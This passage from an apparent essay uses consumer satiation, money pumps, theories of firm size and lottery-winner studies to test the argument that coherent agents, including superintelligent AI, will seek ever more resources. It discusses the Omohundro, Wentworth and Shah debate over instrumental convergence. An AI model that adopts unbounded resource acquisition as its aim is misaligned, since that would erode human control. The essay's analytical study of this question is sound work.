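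Deb and colleagues also build a model in which leftover money matters. In their example, a shopper buys 3 units of fresh produce and 1 pizza when both cost $1. Later produce costs $2, and she buys 1 unit of produce and 4 pizzas for $6. GARP doesn't settle which trip left her better off, since each time the other basket would have cost more than she spent. But the later basket would have cost only $5 at the earlier prices, leaving her a dollar for something else, so she should prefer the earlier prices. They found support for the model in household spending data from Canada and the United Kingdom. However, the model assumes that a leftover dollar is always worth having, which is false for someone with $13 left over and nothing more to buy.

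Leftover money in a partial record of someone's spending is also poor evidence of satiation. A person who leaves the supermarket with cash probably needs it for something else, such as rent. To tell whether she has enough, a researcher would have to see everything she could buy and everything she might be saving for.

### What a money pump does to her

If a trader asked the consumer for her spare $13, she would have no reason to refuse or agree, since she is indifferent. This is not a money pump, because she still ends the day with her 4 apples and 3 loaves, and Gustafsson grants that people who don't want more money can give it away without being irrational.

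The spare money would also protect her if she were incoherent. Suppose she has circular preferences about the colour of her front door and pays a painter one cent for each change, from red to blue to green and back to red. She can complete the circle 433 times and still have $7.01. Until then she has lost nothing she cares about, so the money pump argument gives her no reason to sort out her preferences. Her first losses below $7 are also tiny, since being one cent short lowers her utility by 0.00005, compared with 0.5 for being a dollar short.

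A pump can take things other than money, though. If the consumer also loses an hour of sleep with each repainting, and she would like more sleep, she is worse off after the first lap. The argument can apply to any agent that is short of something, and its force depends on how much the agent minds losing that thing. But nobody can use it to show that she ought to want the $13, since it depends on her losing things she already wants.

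### Does coherence need a resource that the agent always wants?

John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agency, and Rohin Shah, whose objection Grace was answering, debated this when Wentworth reviewed Yudkowsky's essay on coherent decisions. Wentworth argued that the best coherence theorems implicitly assume that a system wants more of some resource, and derive its other preferences from how much of that resource it will give up. The theorems show, roughly, that a system either acts like an expected utility maximizer or wastes resources, meaning it could have got the same results with less.

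Elsewhere Wentworth compares money to a measuring stick for utility, with pizza as his example. Someone pays a dollar to move from anchovy to pepperoni, another to move to mushroom, and a third to get back to anchovy. Either no utility function over toppings fits this person, or more money with the same topping is not always better for them. The consumer with the bliss point fits the second description until her spare $13 runs out.

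Wentworth's assumption requires only that the agent can exchange money for something it wants, not that it wants money for its own sake. The consumer has $20 and nothing to buy beyond her $7 bundle, so she doesn't meet even this requirement.

Shah objected to arguments that leave the assumption out, such as the typical argument that a superintelligent AI will be coherent and will therefore seek resources. He thought this argument was missing a premise, for example that the AI has no preferences about some resource in itself but can use it to affect things it does care about. In his view, people who heard the argument without that premise came away believing that mathematics alone, starting from axioms that are hard to dispute, shows that AI is dangerous.

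Wentworth answered that limited resources are everywhere, and that even a bacterium searching for food has to use them efficiently. Shah agreed that the assumption is often easy to fill in for any particular system, but he objected to the abstract version, which is supposed to hold for anything intelligent. By the end Wentworth thought they basically agreed, though he still worried that many of Shah's readers had come away greatly overestimating how rare and hard it is to apply coherence arguments usefully to real systems.

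Wentworth had also conceded that the argument for agents wanting resources is separate from the coherence theorems and has "highly nontrivial steps", which matters more for the step from coherence to expansion. He expects agents to want resources because of instrumental convergence, the idea that resources help with almost any goal, and he thinks this is a strong argument for agents that have a large effect on the world.

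This is a problem for Omohundro's argument. He reasons that an agent will become coherent because incoherence wastes resources, and then that a coherent agent will want resources. If the first step works only for an agent that already wants resources, the argument partly assumes its conclusion. The assumption is also much weaker than the conclusion, since a person who would rather not lose a cent today may still have no use for a second $20.

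Wentworth's restriction to agents with a large effect on the world is reasonable, since an agent that stops at $7 will not have much effect. But the restriction only identifies which agents are worth worrying about. It does not establish how many coherent agents are of that kind.

### Money for later

The main reply in defense of the view that coherence implies expansion is that the $13 isn't spare. The model covers only one round of shopping, but the consumer will presumably want apples and bread again.

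Suppose she wants (4, 3) in every period, has no income, and earns 5% interest per period on whatever she keeps. She starts with $20, spends $7 and keeps $13, which grows to $13.65. She spends another $7 and keeps $6.65, which grows to $6.98, just under two cents short of her third bundle. So she has a use for all of the $13, and a trader who took it would harm her.

To buy her bundle forever, she needs a fund of $140, because 5% of $140 is $7. Adding the $7 she spends today brings the total to $147. This is 21 times the amount in the one-period model, but it is still finite. If the future is certain, a consumer with $148 has no use for the last dollar.

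The amount depends on the interest rate. At 1% the fund has to be $700, and at 0.1% it has to be $7,000. If savings earn nothing, no finite fund lasts forever, and a consumer who plans for an endless future always wants more. If her plan has an end date, she can have enough with $7 for each period she has left.

Whether a consumer with less than $147 saves also depends on how impatient she is. Suppose she has $100 and values a benefit next period at 90% of the same benefit today. A dollar that she saves becomes $1.05 next period, which she counts as about $0.95 today. If she were spending the same amount in both periods, she would gain by spending more now, so she runs her fund down although she isn't satiated. If she values next period's benefits at more than about 95% of today's, she gains by saving, so she builds her fund up towards $147 and stops there.

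She needs a larger fund if the future is uncertain. If the price of her bundle might double in any period but can never go higher than that, a fund of $280 covers the worst case forever. In general, she can be sure of having enough if there is a maximum her bundle can cost per period and a minimum rate of return on her savings that is above zero. The fund she needs is the maximum cost divided by the minimum rate of return, and she wants nothing beyond that.

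Without a ceiling she can never be sure. Consider only the next period, with no interest. Her bundle will cost $7 with a probability of one half, $14 with a probability of one quarter, $28 with a probability of one eighth, and so on, with the price doubling and the probability halving each time. Some possible price always exceeds her savings, so an extra dollar always has some value to her. The value shrinks quickly:

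| Savings | Chance that they fall short | Utility of one more dollar |
|---|---|---|
| $7 | 50% | 0.67 |
| $14 | 25% | 0.17 |
| $28 | 12.5% | 0.042 |
| $56 | 6.3% | 0.010 |
| $112 | 3.1% | 0.0026 |

Each time she doubles her savings, the value of the next dollar falls to a quarter of what it was. It falls faster than the risk because in the worst cases the price is so high that a dollar buys very little.

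This consumer resembles the agent that could never be certain its car was red. If she gives up no utility to get dollars, she keeps taking them forever, although she wants nothing beyond 4 apples and 3 loaves. If she gives up 0.01 in utility for each dollar, she stops at about $60. If she gives up 0.001, she stops at about $200, so giving up a tenth as much utility per dollar makes her buffer a little more than three times as large.

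## Why a profit-maximizing firm stops growing

Unlike the consumer with the bliss point, a profit-maximizing firm always prefers more profit, because it values the billionth dollar as much as the first. If it stays small, the reason must be its costs or the demand for its products.

### One goal and four outcomes

Suppose a firm can sell as many lamps as it likes at $10 each, and making q lamps costs q²/20 dollars. The 100th lamp adds $9.95 to the total cost and the 101st would add $10.05, so the firm makes 100. It takes in $1,000, spends $500 and earns a profit of $500.

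If the price doubled to $20, the firm would make 200 lamps and earn a profit of $2,000. But if the price stayed at $10, a gift of a million dollars would not change the firm's output, since the 101st lamp would still lose five cents.

Each lamp costs more than the last because this firm has decreasing returns to scale. If it doubles all its inputs, its output rises only from 100 lamps to 141. A firm with constant returns would get exactly twice the output, so every lamp would cost the same as long as input prices didn't change. If that cost is $8, the firm earns $2 on each lamp. No level of output maximizes its profit, because one more lamp would always earn another $2. With increasing returns, the incentive to grow would be even stronger, because each lamp would cost less than the one before.

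Constant returns are hard to rule out, because a firm with one profitable lamp workshop could apparently build an identical one next door, and then a third. But if it kept building, it would eventually run short of people willing to pay $10 for a lamp.

Suppose the firm is the only seller and must lower its price to sell more, so that it can sell q lamps at 20 − q/10 dollars each. If each lamp costs $8 to make, the firm makes 60, sells them at $14 and earns a profit of $360. It could sell a 61st lamp for $13.90, but it would have to take ten cents off the other 60 too. Its revenue would rise by only $7.90, which is less than the lamp costs to make.

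Even if lamps cost nothing to make, the firm would make only 100, sell them at $10 each and earn $1,000, though buyers would take 200 if the lamps were free. A 101st lamp would bring in $9.90, but to sell it the firm would have to cut the price of the other 100 by 10 cents each, losing $10.

| Price of a lamp | Cost of making q lamps | Output | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | q²/20 | 100 | $500 |
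| $10 | 8q | no maximum | no maximum |
| 20 − q/10 | 8q | 60, at $14 each | $360 |
| 20 − q/10 | 0 | 100, at $10 each | $1,000 |

As costs fell, the agent with two wants expanded roughly in proportion. For the lamp maker, a fall from $8 to nothing adds only 40 lamps, because its money comes from buyers and making more lamps beyond that wouldn't bring in more. An agent that wanted the lamps for itself would not have this limit.

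### More than one product

The demand for lamps limits how many lamps the firm sells, but not how many other products it makes. If it can also make chairs, and the demand and costs are the same as for lamps at $8, it earns another $360 in profit. Ten such products earn it $3,600. If there were always another such market to enter, its profit would again have no maximum.

Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, objected to explaining a firm's size by the point at which another unit costs more than it brings in. That theory assumes a single product, so he thought it couldn't have much practical significance. He also quoted the economist Frank Knight, who thought that the prospect of monopoly profits gave firms a powerful incentive to "continuous and unlimited expansion". Knight reasoned that some equally powerful force must make firms less efficient as they grow, since otherwise competition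 wouldn't survive, but he doubted that economists could find general principles behind it.

Suppose the firm must pay to organize each market it enters, at $50 for the first, $100 for the second, $150 for the third and so on. It enters seven markets, because the seventh costs $350 to organize and earns $360, while the eighth would cost $400. Its total profit is $1,120. If every market cost $50 to organize, the firm would never stop expanding, since each new market would add $310 in profit. Organizing costs therefore limit the firm's growth only if the cost per market rises as the firm grows.

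### Making or buying

Coase began by asking why firms exist when buying and selling can coordinate production without anyone in charge. He answered that using a market has costs. A buyer has to find out the relevant prices, then negotiate and conclude a separate contract for each exchange. An employer replaces many of these contracts with one, in which a worker agrees to follow directions within certain limits.

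Coase then asked why, if organizing work inside a firm saves these costs, one big firm doesn't carry out all production. He offered three explanations. As the firm grows, the cost of organizing one more transaction may rise, and the person in charge may more often fail to put workers and materials to their most valuable uses. The firm may also have to pay more for what it needs, for example because some people would rather run a small business than a department of a large one. The firm expands until organizing one more transaction would cost it as much as carrying out that transaction on the open market, or as much as it would cost another firm to organize it.

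The lamp maker might need twelve jobs done, from bending the metal to delivering the lamps. Hiring an outsider for any of them costs $32 in searching and haggling. Organizing the jobs inside the firm costs $5 for the first, $10 for the second, $15 for the third and so on. The firm takes on six jobs, because the sixth costs $30 to organize and a seventh would cost $35, and it hires outsiders for the other six. If better management halved its organizing costs, it would take on all twelve. If searching and haggling costs instead fell to $17 per job, it would keep only three. With both changes, it would stay at six.

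Coase noted that the telephone makes it cheaper to run a firm spread over several places but also cheaper to deal with other firms. Whether such an invention makes firms larger or smaller depends on which cost it reduces more. A sales tax tends to make firms larger because it falls on exchanges between firms but not on the same exchanges inside one firm.

He also argued that even if some jobs were cheaper to buy than to organize internally, whatever the size of the firm, this would not explain why there are many firms. It would explain why markets exist, but one firm could still own everything else.

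### Orders that pass through many levels

Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, proposed that organizing gets harder with size because subordinates carry out only a fraction of their superior's intentions. He called this shortfall control loss and assumed that it accumulates at every level of the hierarchy. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) quotes his argument at length.

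Williamson based his argument partly on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, in which people passed stories and drawings along a chain. In one, eighteen people redrew an owl, each copying the previous version, and the last drawing was a recognizable cat. Orders passed down a hierarchy and reports passed up it are distorted in much the same way. Williamson expected some distortion even when everyone shares the top manager's aims, and more when they don't.

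In his model, each manager supervises s people, each subordinate carries out a fraction a of the superior's intentions, and the firm has n levels. The bottom level then has s^(n−1) workers, who carry out a fraction a^(n−1) of what the top manager intends. For a numerical example, let each manager supervise ten people who each carry out 90% of what the manager wants. A worker who did exactly what the top manager intended would earn the firm $200 a day, and everyone's wage is $100 a day. (Williamson's model pays managers more at each higher level, which would limit the firm sooner.)

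| Levels | Staff | Share of top manager's intentions carried out | Daily profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 90% | $700 |
| 3 | 111 | 81% | $5,100 |
| 4 | 1,111 | 73% | $34,700 |
| 5 | 11,111 | 66% | $201,100 |
| 6 | 111,111 | 59% | $698,700 |
| 7 | 1,111,111 | 53% | −$4,822,900 |

The firm stops growing at six levels. With seven, each worker at the bottom would bring in about $106 a day, but total wages, including managers' pay, would come to about $111 per bottom-level worker. Without control loss, each new level would multiply profit roughly tenfold, and the firm would grow forever.

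Any constant loss eventually stops this firm from growing, but the size at which it stops depends heavily on the rate of loss. If each level loses 20%, the most profitable size is 111 people. At 15% it is 1,111. At 5% the firm would grow to twelve levels and more than 100 billion staff, far more than the world's population. Control loss can therefore explain the size of real firms only if it is fairly large, and a small improvement in how faithfully people, or AI agents, carry out instructions could raise the limit a great deal.

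A firm can reduce the loss at each level by giving managers fewer people to supervise, but it then needs more levels. A hundred workers need three levels if each manager supervises ten people, and four if each supervises five.

Calvo and Wellisz (1978) argue that whether control loss limits a firm's size depends on how the firm supervises its staff. If employees can't tell when someone is monitoring them, the number of levels of hierarchy places no limit on the firm's size. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this result, saying that it holds only under bold extra assumptions. Even if it does hold, unannounced monitoring mainly addresses laziness, and a hard-working employee can still misunderstand an order.

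Robin Marris and Dennis Mueller argued in 1980 that effective monitoring can keep errors from accumulating. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn object that a copy can never be more faithful than its original. That is true when each person sees only the previous version, but a top manager can also call the factory and ask what order arrived. In the example above, checks that only cut the loss from 10% to 5% per level would remove the limit for practical purposes.

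In Robert Lucas's 1978 theory, a manager's capacity limits the size of the firm. Managers differ in talent, but each gets less out of every additional worker as the team grows. Suppose a manager's team of n workers brings in 100 × √n dollars a day, and each worker costs $5 a day. Profit is highest with 100 workers, at $500 a day. A manager twice as talented, whose team brings in 200 × √n, would employ 400 workers and earn $2,000. More talented managers run larger firms, though still of limited size, so the economy has firms of many sizes.

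A busy manager can hire other managers, and *On the Design of Hierarchies* (1999) models this response. In the model, owners have the final say over a firm's decisions but too little time to make them all, so they delegate to subordinates, who also run out of time and delegate further. Delegation gets around the limit on one person's attention, but it also creates the levels at which Williamson's losses arise.

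### Why not buy small firms and leave them alone?

A firm might avoid these problems by buying other firms and letting them carry on as before. Williamson (1988), in *The Logic of Economic Organization*, used this possibility to ask why a large firm can't do everything that a collection of small firms can do, and more.

Suppose a carmaker buys the company that makes its brakes and tells it to go on as before, except when stepping in would bring a net gain. The combined firm should never do worse than the two separate ones, and it should sometimes do better. The same reasoning supports each further purchase, until a single firm owns everything. Williamson called this policy of intervening only for a net gain selective intervention, and argued that it can't work.

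His Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics* (Williamson, 2009), sets out the promises that the two sides would have to keep:

- The carmaker promises that the brake division will keep its own earnings, so that its managers have the same reason to work hard as before.
- The brake division promises to take good care of its machines, which now belong to the carmaker.
- The carmaker promises to step in only when it expects a net gain.
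- The carmaker promises to report those gains honestly and share them as agreed.

None of these promises is self-enforcing. The carmaker controls the accounts, so it can charge the division for depreciation or set a low internal price for brakes. Neglect of the machines is discovered late and is hard to prove. The carmaker can claim that stepping in was justified when it wasn't. Two independent companies could take such a dispute to court, but courts generally don't enforce promises between divisions of the same firm.

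Williamson compares the problem to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he couldn't follow the Sirens' song. If he had also told them to loosen the ropes when the ship was in danger, they couldn't have known whether to believe him when he shouted that it was. A head office that reserves the right to step in for good reasons is in a similar position, because its subordinates can't easily tell good reasons from bad ones.

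Suppose the head of the brake company can save $100,000 a year with extra effort that she would make only for $60,000 or more. As the owner she keeps all the savings, so she makes the effort. After the sale she expects the carmaker's accountants to take half, leaving her $50,000, so she doesn't make the effort. The sale therefore destroys $40,000 of value a year, and it is worthwhile only if the two companies save more than that by no longer haggling with each other.

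In practice, Williamson thinks, a firm responds by weakening the rewards and adding supervision, which brings the costs of bureaucracy. It gains most from an acquisition when the two sides have invested in equipment or skills that are of little use to anyone else, because as separate companies each could demand better terms whenever circumstances changed. He mentions General Motors' purchase of the computer services company EDS, in which the two made an unusual effort to keep strong rewards. This effort led to long disputes, partly over the prices EDS charged its new parent, and the companies had to revise the arrangement.

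Not everyone accepts this explanation. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued in 1986 that integration distorts investment even if it adds no bureaucracy. Whoever gives up control over later decisions has less reason to invest beforehand, so it also matters which company buys the other. Klein (2010), in *Google Tries Selective Intervention?*, prefers Ludwig von Mises's economic calculation argument, that a firm needs outside market prices to work out whether its activities are worthwhile. Foss (2006), in *Is Selective Intervention Really "Impossible"?*, calls Williamson's idea one of the most difficult in the theory of the firm.

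These economists disagree about what goes wrong in a very large firm, but none of them says that it stops growing because its owners have enough profit. Williamson's explanation requires several people in the firm who can't trust one another's promises. If one agent ran every workshop itself, with no loss of attention and nobody to make promises to, his objection to adding the identical workshop next door would no longer apply.

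### Who wants the profit

A firm that has run out of good projects should hand its remaining profit to its owners. Suppose the lamp maker has $1,000 and three possible projects that cost $300 each. A new workshop would return 15% a year, a shop 9% and a warehouse 5%. Its owners could earn 7% by investing in other companies of similar risk. The firm should pay for the workshop and the shop, and give the owners the other $400. The warehouse would add $15 a year to the firm's income, but the owners could earn $21 by investing that $300 elsewhere, and economists count that $21 as part of the warehouse's cost.

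A firm can make a payout like this and still have an unlimited desire for profit. If the return on the warehouse rose to 8%, the firm would build it and pay out only $100.

The firm could also invest the $400 in other companies itself. In a simple model with no taxes and perfectly loyal managers, this would leave the owners no worse off. But owners may want to spend the money, and they may not trust the managers with it. Williamson describes two views of takeovers that start from this distrust. On one view, managers buy other companies because they want to run something bigger. On the other, takeovers correct the problem by replacing managers with buyers who care more about profit.

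Economists can give a firm the single goal of profit because its owners, whatever their tastes, can use a larger income to buy more of what they like. Suppose the consumer with the bliss point owns a tenth of the lamp maker that earns $500. Her share is $50, but she needs only $7. She would be just as well off if the firm earned $70, but she has no reason to object to the other $430, and her co-owners may want it. A firm can therefore pursue profit without limit even if nearly all its owners are satiated, as long as one of them wants more and the others don't mind. If she also had to run the firm and found the work stressful, she would mind, and she might well settle for less profit.

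Coase considered whether firms exist because some people enjoy directing others. He thought this couldn't be the main reason, since such people would have to pay to do so, and most managers receive a salary for it. He allowed exceptions, such as small shopkeepers who reportedly earned less than their assistants.

### Telling a firm from a satiated consumer

While prices and costs stay the same, the first lamp maker and the consumer with $20 look alike, and a gift of a million dollars would not change what either does. But if the lamp maker's costs fell by half, to q²/40, it would make 200 lamps, because the cost of making more had kept it from growing. The consumer would buy no more food at half the price, because she already has as much as she wants.

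The firm is strong evidence that an unbounded goal can produce bounded behavior. Three of the four lamp makers settled on 100 lamps or fewer, although each would always have preferred another dollar. The fourth had the same goal but never stopped growing, because its costs were constant and its supply of buyers was endless. Economists assumed that the firm's goal was unbounded, so the firm is only weak evidence that coherent agents have bounded goals.

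## Whether people stop wanting more

Real people could resemble either the satiated consumer or the firm that always prefers another dollar, and we couldn't tell which from their shopping receipts. Their behavior as they become richer is more informative. If their wants run out, their spending should stop rising, and they should give up any paid work they don't enjoy.

### Enough of one thing

An Engel curve shows how much households with different incomes spend on one kind of good. Suppose a family with an income of $30,000 spends $6,000 a year on food, one with $60,000 spends $8,000, and one with $120,000 spends $8,500. The curve nearly flattens above $60,000, which suggests that the richest family has almost all the food it wants.

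A falling share of income spent on food is not enough to show that people stop wanting more of it. If families earning $30,000, $60,000 and $120,000 spent $6,000, $9,000 and $13,500 on food, the share would fall from 20% to about 11%. But each doubling of income would still raise food spending by half, so none of these families would be close to having enough.

Economists often cite flat Engel curves as evidence that households change what they buy as they get richer. In *The evolution of Engel curves and its implications for structural change theory*, Moneta and Chai (2014) point out that few researchers had checked how many goods have flat curves, or whether the rate of flattening changes over time. In *Escaping Satiation Dynamics*, a companion paper on British households, Chai and Moneta (2014) examine how well comparing richer and poorer households predicts the growth of demand over time.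 Such comparisons can fail to predict growth when sellers invent something new. In 1985 a rich family might have had as many telephones as it could use, so a comparison of families that year would have suggested that spending on telephones had peaked, but mobile phones later created new demand.

Satiation in food is plausible enough that economists build it into their research. Echenique, Lee and Shum chose to study groceries in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* partly because they didn't expect food spending to change much with income, but they didn't test this assumption.

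Even if the Engel curve for every existing good flattened at some income, people's total wants might have no limit. A family that has enough food can spend its next raise on a bigger house, and then on travel, much as the agent with two wants turned to its second. To find out whether people run out of uses for money, researchers have to look at total spending, work and saving.

### What lottery winners do

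Rich people may have become rich because they wanted money more than others did, so comparing them with poor people can't show how having money changes what a person wants. Lotteries come closer to an experiment because the amount each player wins is random.

In *Estimating the Effect of Unearned Income on Labor Earnings, Savings, and Consumption* (2001), Imbens, Rubin and Sacerdote surveyed people who had played the Massachusetts lottery in the mid-1980s. According to Neri's *Labor & Personnel Economics*, they compared winners of between $22,000 and $9.7 million, paid in yearly instalments over 20 years, with people who had won a single prize of under $5,000. They matched both groups to official earnings records for the six years before and after the win.

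Each extra dollar of yearly prize money reduced yearly earnings by about 11 cents, and by more for people between 55 and 65. According to a summary of the study by the research network J-PAL, winners of major prizes, excluding the very largest, saved about 16% of what they had received, and they saved a larger share as more of the prize came in.

Sweden provides a much larger sample. Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues found in *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* that lottery winners there earned modestly less, both immediately and in later years, and that the drop was similar across ages, sexes and levels of education. They estimated that each extra dollar reduces lifetime earnings by 17 cents if a person receives it at age 20 but by only 4 cents at age 60, when there are fewer working years left to cut back.

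*The Effect of Wealth on Household Labor Supply* (Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, 2013), an early draft of the Swedish work, used records on roughly 2.5 million lottery players. It found that winning reduced earnings for more than ten years, with no evidence that the effect was non-linear, so the second $100,000 reduced earnings by roughly as much as the first. If many winners had reached a point where they had enough, money beyond that point should have changed nothing, and the effect should have faded as prizes grew. But the draft was preliminary, and very large prizes are rare, so it provides little evidence about multimillionaires.

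In *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth* (2023), Golosov, Graber and colleagues found a stronger response in official records on American lottery winners. An extra dollar of unearned income in a given period reduced a household's earnings by about 50 cents and its taxes on those earnings by 10 cents, so its spending rose by 60 cents. Households with higher incomes cut their earnings by more.

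These estimates don't all measure the same thing. The Swedish figures compare lifetime earnings with the whole prize, while the American figure of 50 cents compares a household's earnings with its unearned income in the same period. Taxes and pensions also differ between the countries. But all three teams found that winners worked less, and none found that they stopped caring about money. The winners didn't act like people who already had everything they could buy, who would spend none of an extra dollar, or like people who wanted only to accumulate, who would work as much as before and save the whole dollar.

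Someone who works less can also still want more. Like the plumber who preferred a free Saturday to the fee, a lottery winner who cuts her hours might work the hours she gave up if the pay were higher. Free time is one more thing she wants, and the prize lets her take more of it. Unlike money, free time is limited to 24 hours a day.

Lottery studies probably understate how many people are satiated. People who have no use for more money have little reason to buy a ticket, except for fun, so the samples contain few of them. The random draw makes winners comparable with other players, but not with people who never play. Neri adds that even among players, the comparison holds only for people who bought the same number of tickets.

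### Why richer people save more

If rich people had enough of everything, they might stop adding to their wealth. Choi, Kariv and colleagues note in *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2013) that in standard models of saving over a lifetime, people with high and low lifetime incomes save the same share. Karen Dynan, Jonathan Skinner and Stephen Zeldes tested this prediction on American households in 2004 and found that people with higher lifetime incomes save a larger share. The Massachusetts winners who saved more of their prize as it came in fit the same pattern.

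We would expect this if people eventually had enough goods but kept wanting more wealth. Economists have several other explanations, which differ in whether the saver would ever have enough.

She may be saving in case of illness or the loss of her business. If so, she will probably stop at some point, as the consumer facing unpredictable prices did.

The consumer with the bliss point may also want to leave money to her children. A bequest to two children would add only a limited amount to the $147 she needed to buy her $7 bundle in every period forever at 5% interest. If she wanted to feed descendants whose number grew by 2% each period, she would need $245. If their number grew by 5% or more, no amount would be enough.

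A consumer may want status, which depends on what other people have. A woman who wants to be the richest person in her town has enough when she is a dollar richer than anyone else there. If her neighbour wants the same thing, neither ever has enough, although each would be content if the other stopped competing.

Finally, she may want wealth for itself. This is the only one of the four motives that has no end under any circumstances.

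A bank balance doesn't show why someone saved, so researchers can distinguish motives for saving only by looking at who keeps saving and when. A childless woman who is still adding to her fortune at 85 is probably not saving for heirs, but she may be afraid of the cost of nursing care. The higher saving rates of the rich are therefore good evidence that people don't become satiated with wealth as early as they do with food, but much weaker evidence that anyone's want for wealth is endless.

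### Are consistent people richer?

If coherence leads to accumulation, consistent people should end up richer than inconsistent people with the same income. Choi and colleagues tested this on 1,182 adults from a Dutch panel that represents the country's Dutch-speaking population. In each of 25 rounds, a participant divided points between two accounts, knowing that chance would decide which one paid. The price of a point differed between the accounts and changed from round to round. At the end, one round counted for money, at €0.25 a point.

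The participants scored 0.881 on average on the CCEI, a measure of consistency that runs from 0 to 1. High-income participants scored 3.3 percentage points higher than low-income ones, and young participants scored 5.1 points higher than old ones.

Choi and colleagues then compared each household's wealth, excluding pensions, with the score of the person who managed its finances. In their main sample of 517 households, a score one standard deviation higher (about 0.13 on the scale) was associated with 18% more wealth, after adjusting for income, education, occupation, age and family. The figure ranged from 15% to 19% across their main results. It hardly changed when they also adjusted for income in earlier years, attitudes to risk, conscientiousness or expected length of life.

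Consistency is modestly linked to wealth. All the variables in the main analysis together account for only about 18% of the variation in the logarithm of wealth. That analysis also leaves out 74 households whose debts exceeded their assets. When the researchers measured wealth in euros, which let them include such households, one standard deviation more consistency was associated with only about €13,500 more wealth, and this result was less certain. Consistency was also not assigned at random, and having money to manage may teach people to choose more consistently.

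If consistency does make people richer, it could do so by reducing waste or by making them want more wealth. Suppose two households each save €5,000 a year for 25 years. One earns 3% a year, and the other earns 4.25% by avoiding bad accounts and needless fees. The second household ends up with about 18% more wealth, although it wanted no more than the first. It would also have ended up with about 18% more if it had earned 3% but wanted wealth more and saved €5,900 a year. Only the greater desire for wealth would support the step from coherence to expansion.

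Choi and colleagues also looked at where people kept their wealth, and the results favour the idea that consistent people waste less. People with higher consistency scores kept somewhat less of their wealth in checking and savings accounts, which pay little interest. A score one standard deviation higher was also associated with a 4.7 percentage point higher probability of owning a home. Buying a house in the Netherlands is often a good deal, because the country taxes home ownership very lightly and lets owners deduct mortgage interest. These results show differences in how well people invest, but none of them measures whether consistent people are less easily satisfied.

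Another finding by Choi and colleagues fits this reading less well. A participant can be perfectly consistent and still waste money, for instance by always putting every point in the first account, even when points in the second are cheaper. They built a stricter score that detects this kind of waste. If avoiding waste fully explained the link between consistency and wealth, we might expect the stricter score to help predict wealth. It didn't once they accounted for the ordinary score, though the estimate was imprecise and they think the stricter score may just be noisier.

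The experiment could not have detected satiation, because participants had to spend their whole budget in every round. In an earlier experiment on giving, by Fisman, Kariv and Markovits, people were free to leave money unspent, and most didn't. Those who did were often inconsistent in their other choices too, so they were probably confused rather than satisfied with what they had. But the sums in such experiments are small, and few people are rich enough to ignore a few more euros.

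A laboratory score also probably doesn't measure how coherent a person is in general. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, gave a similar task to 1,055 customers of a Chinese supermarket chain and computed a second score from two years of their meat and vegetable purchases. The average scores were almost identical, at 0.941 in the experiment and 0.946 in the supermarket, but customers' scores in the experiment were uncorrelated with their scores in the supermarket.

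The supermarket score is noisy, so it could miss a real link. The same customers' scores correlated at only 0.11 to 0.19 across years, so the score could hardly have correlated strongly with anything else. In a second experiment with 302 customers, scores on tasks about risk, giving and food correlated at 0.25 to 0.41. Chen and colleagues suggest that consistency may be several skills rather than one. If so, the Dutch result links wealth to skill at a particular kind of financial choice, which again looks more like wasting less than like wanting more.

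### How much could a money pump take?

Omohundro expects agents to become coherent because incoherence wastes resources. How much reason people have to change depends on how much they lose through incoherence. To measure this loss, Echenique and colleagues used checkout records from 494 households that shopped at four grocery stores in a Midwestern American city between June 1991 and June 1993. They grouped each household's purchases into 26 four-week periods and looked for contradictions between periods.

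Their index is the share of a shopper's spending that a trader could take. The shopper paid $10 for each of two baskets that cost $8 in the other week. A trader could buy each basket in its cheap week and sell it to her in its expensive one, making $4 on sales of $20, so her score is 20%.

Of the 494 households, 396 contradicted themselves at least once. The typical contradiction was worth about 6% of food spending, which Echenique and colleagues put at $12.80 on an average monthly bill of $213. But households averaged only about three contradictions among the 325 possible pairs of periods. Since each one involves two periods, a trader who exploited all three would have taken roughly $77 over two years, or 1.4% of a food bill of about $5,500.

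Even these losses may be partly due to errors in the price data. The researchers knew the shelf prices but not all the coupons that shoppers could have used, and they found that price errors of this size could account for every contradiction. However, their test rarely detects inconsistency. When they simulated 494 households that chose at random, only three or four contradicted themselves. So these records can't show that the shoppers were rational, and are better evidence that inconsistency costs shoppers little.

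Older, poorer and less educated households had larger potential losses, which broadly matches the Dutch pattern. But a loss of 1.4% on groceries can't explain an 18% gap in wealth. If inconsistency makes people poorer, it probably does so through bigger decisions such as mortgages and pensions. The trader who would collect these losses is also fictional, and Echenique and colleagues take no position on whether real traders would drive inconsistent shoppers out of the market. Shoppers have hardly any reason to become more coherent when the potential loss is so small and nobody is exploiting them.

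### What people do with free money

A lottery prize is about as close as most people come to getting resources for nothing. The winners took the money and spent much of it, so they had not run out of wants. People look somewhat expansive in the sense that they accept more when it is free. The evidence for satiation is also much weaker for total wealth than for food.

Lottery winners didn't behave as if they wanted as much money as possible. An agent that valued resources above everything else would have kept its job and invested the whole prize in getting more. The Massachusetts winners saved about a sixth of theirs, and the American households in the later study gave up half a dollar of pay for each dollar they won. The pay people require for additional work seems to rise with their wealth, and for many of them it eventually exceeds what anyone will offer.

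But no winner could have acquired a million times her prize with little effort or risk, so the evidence doesn't rebut the objection that a far more capable agent could acquire more with much less of both. It does count against the idea that ordinary wants turn into a plan to acquire everything once an agent has the means to pursue them. Most people with more money than they need for food and shelter use some of it to work less.

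## How far firms grow, and why some keep growing

A firm can't take part of its gains as free time, as a lottery winner can, and economists expect it to keep growing until costs or a shortage of buyers stops it. A firm's size could also depend on what the people running it want or what its competitors do. Records of how big firms get, how long they last and what they do with their profits help separate these causes.

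### Firms have no usual size

Suppose one size were cheapest for nearly every kind of business. Most firms would then be close to that size. Axtell found nothing of the sort. In Axtell (2001), *Zipf distribution of US firm sizes*, the chance that an American firm is larger than a given size is inversely proportional to that size. According to Science News, he used Census Bureau data from 1997 on about 5.5 million firms and measured size by the number of employees. If the rule held exactly and every firm had at least one worker, the numbers would look like this:

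| Workers | Firms at least this large |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 million |
| 10 | 550,000 |
| 100 | 55,000 |
| 1,000 | 5,500 |
| 10,000 | 550 |
| 100,000 | 55 |
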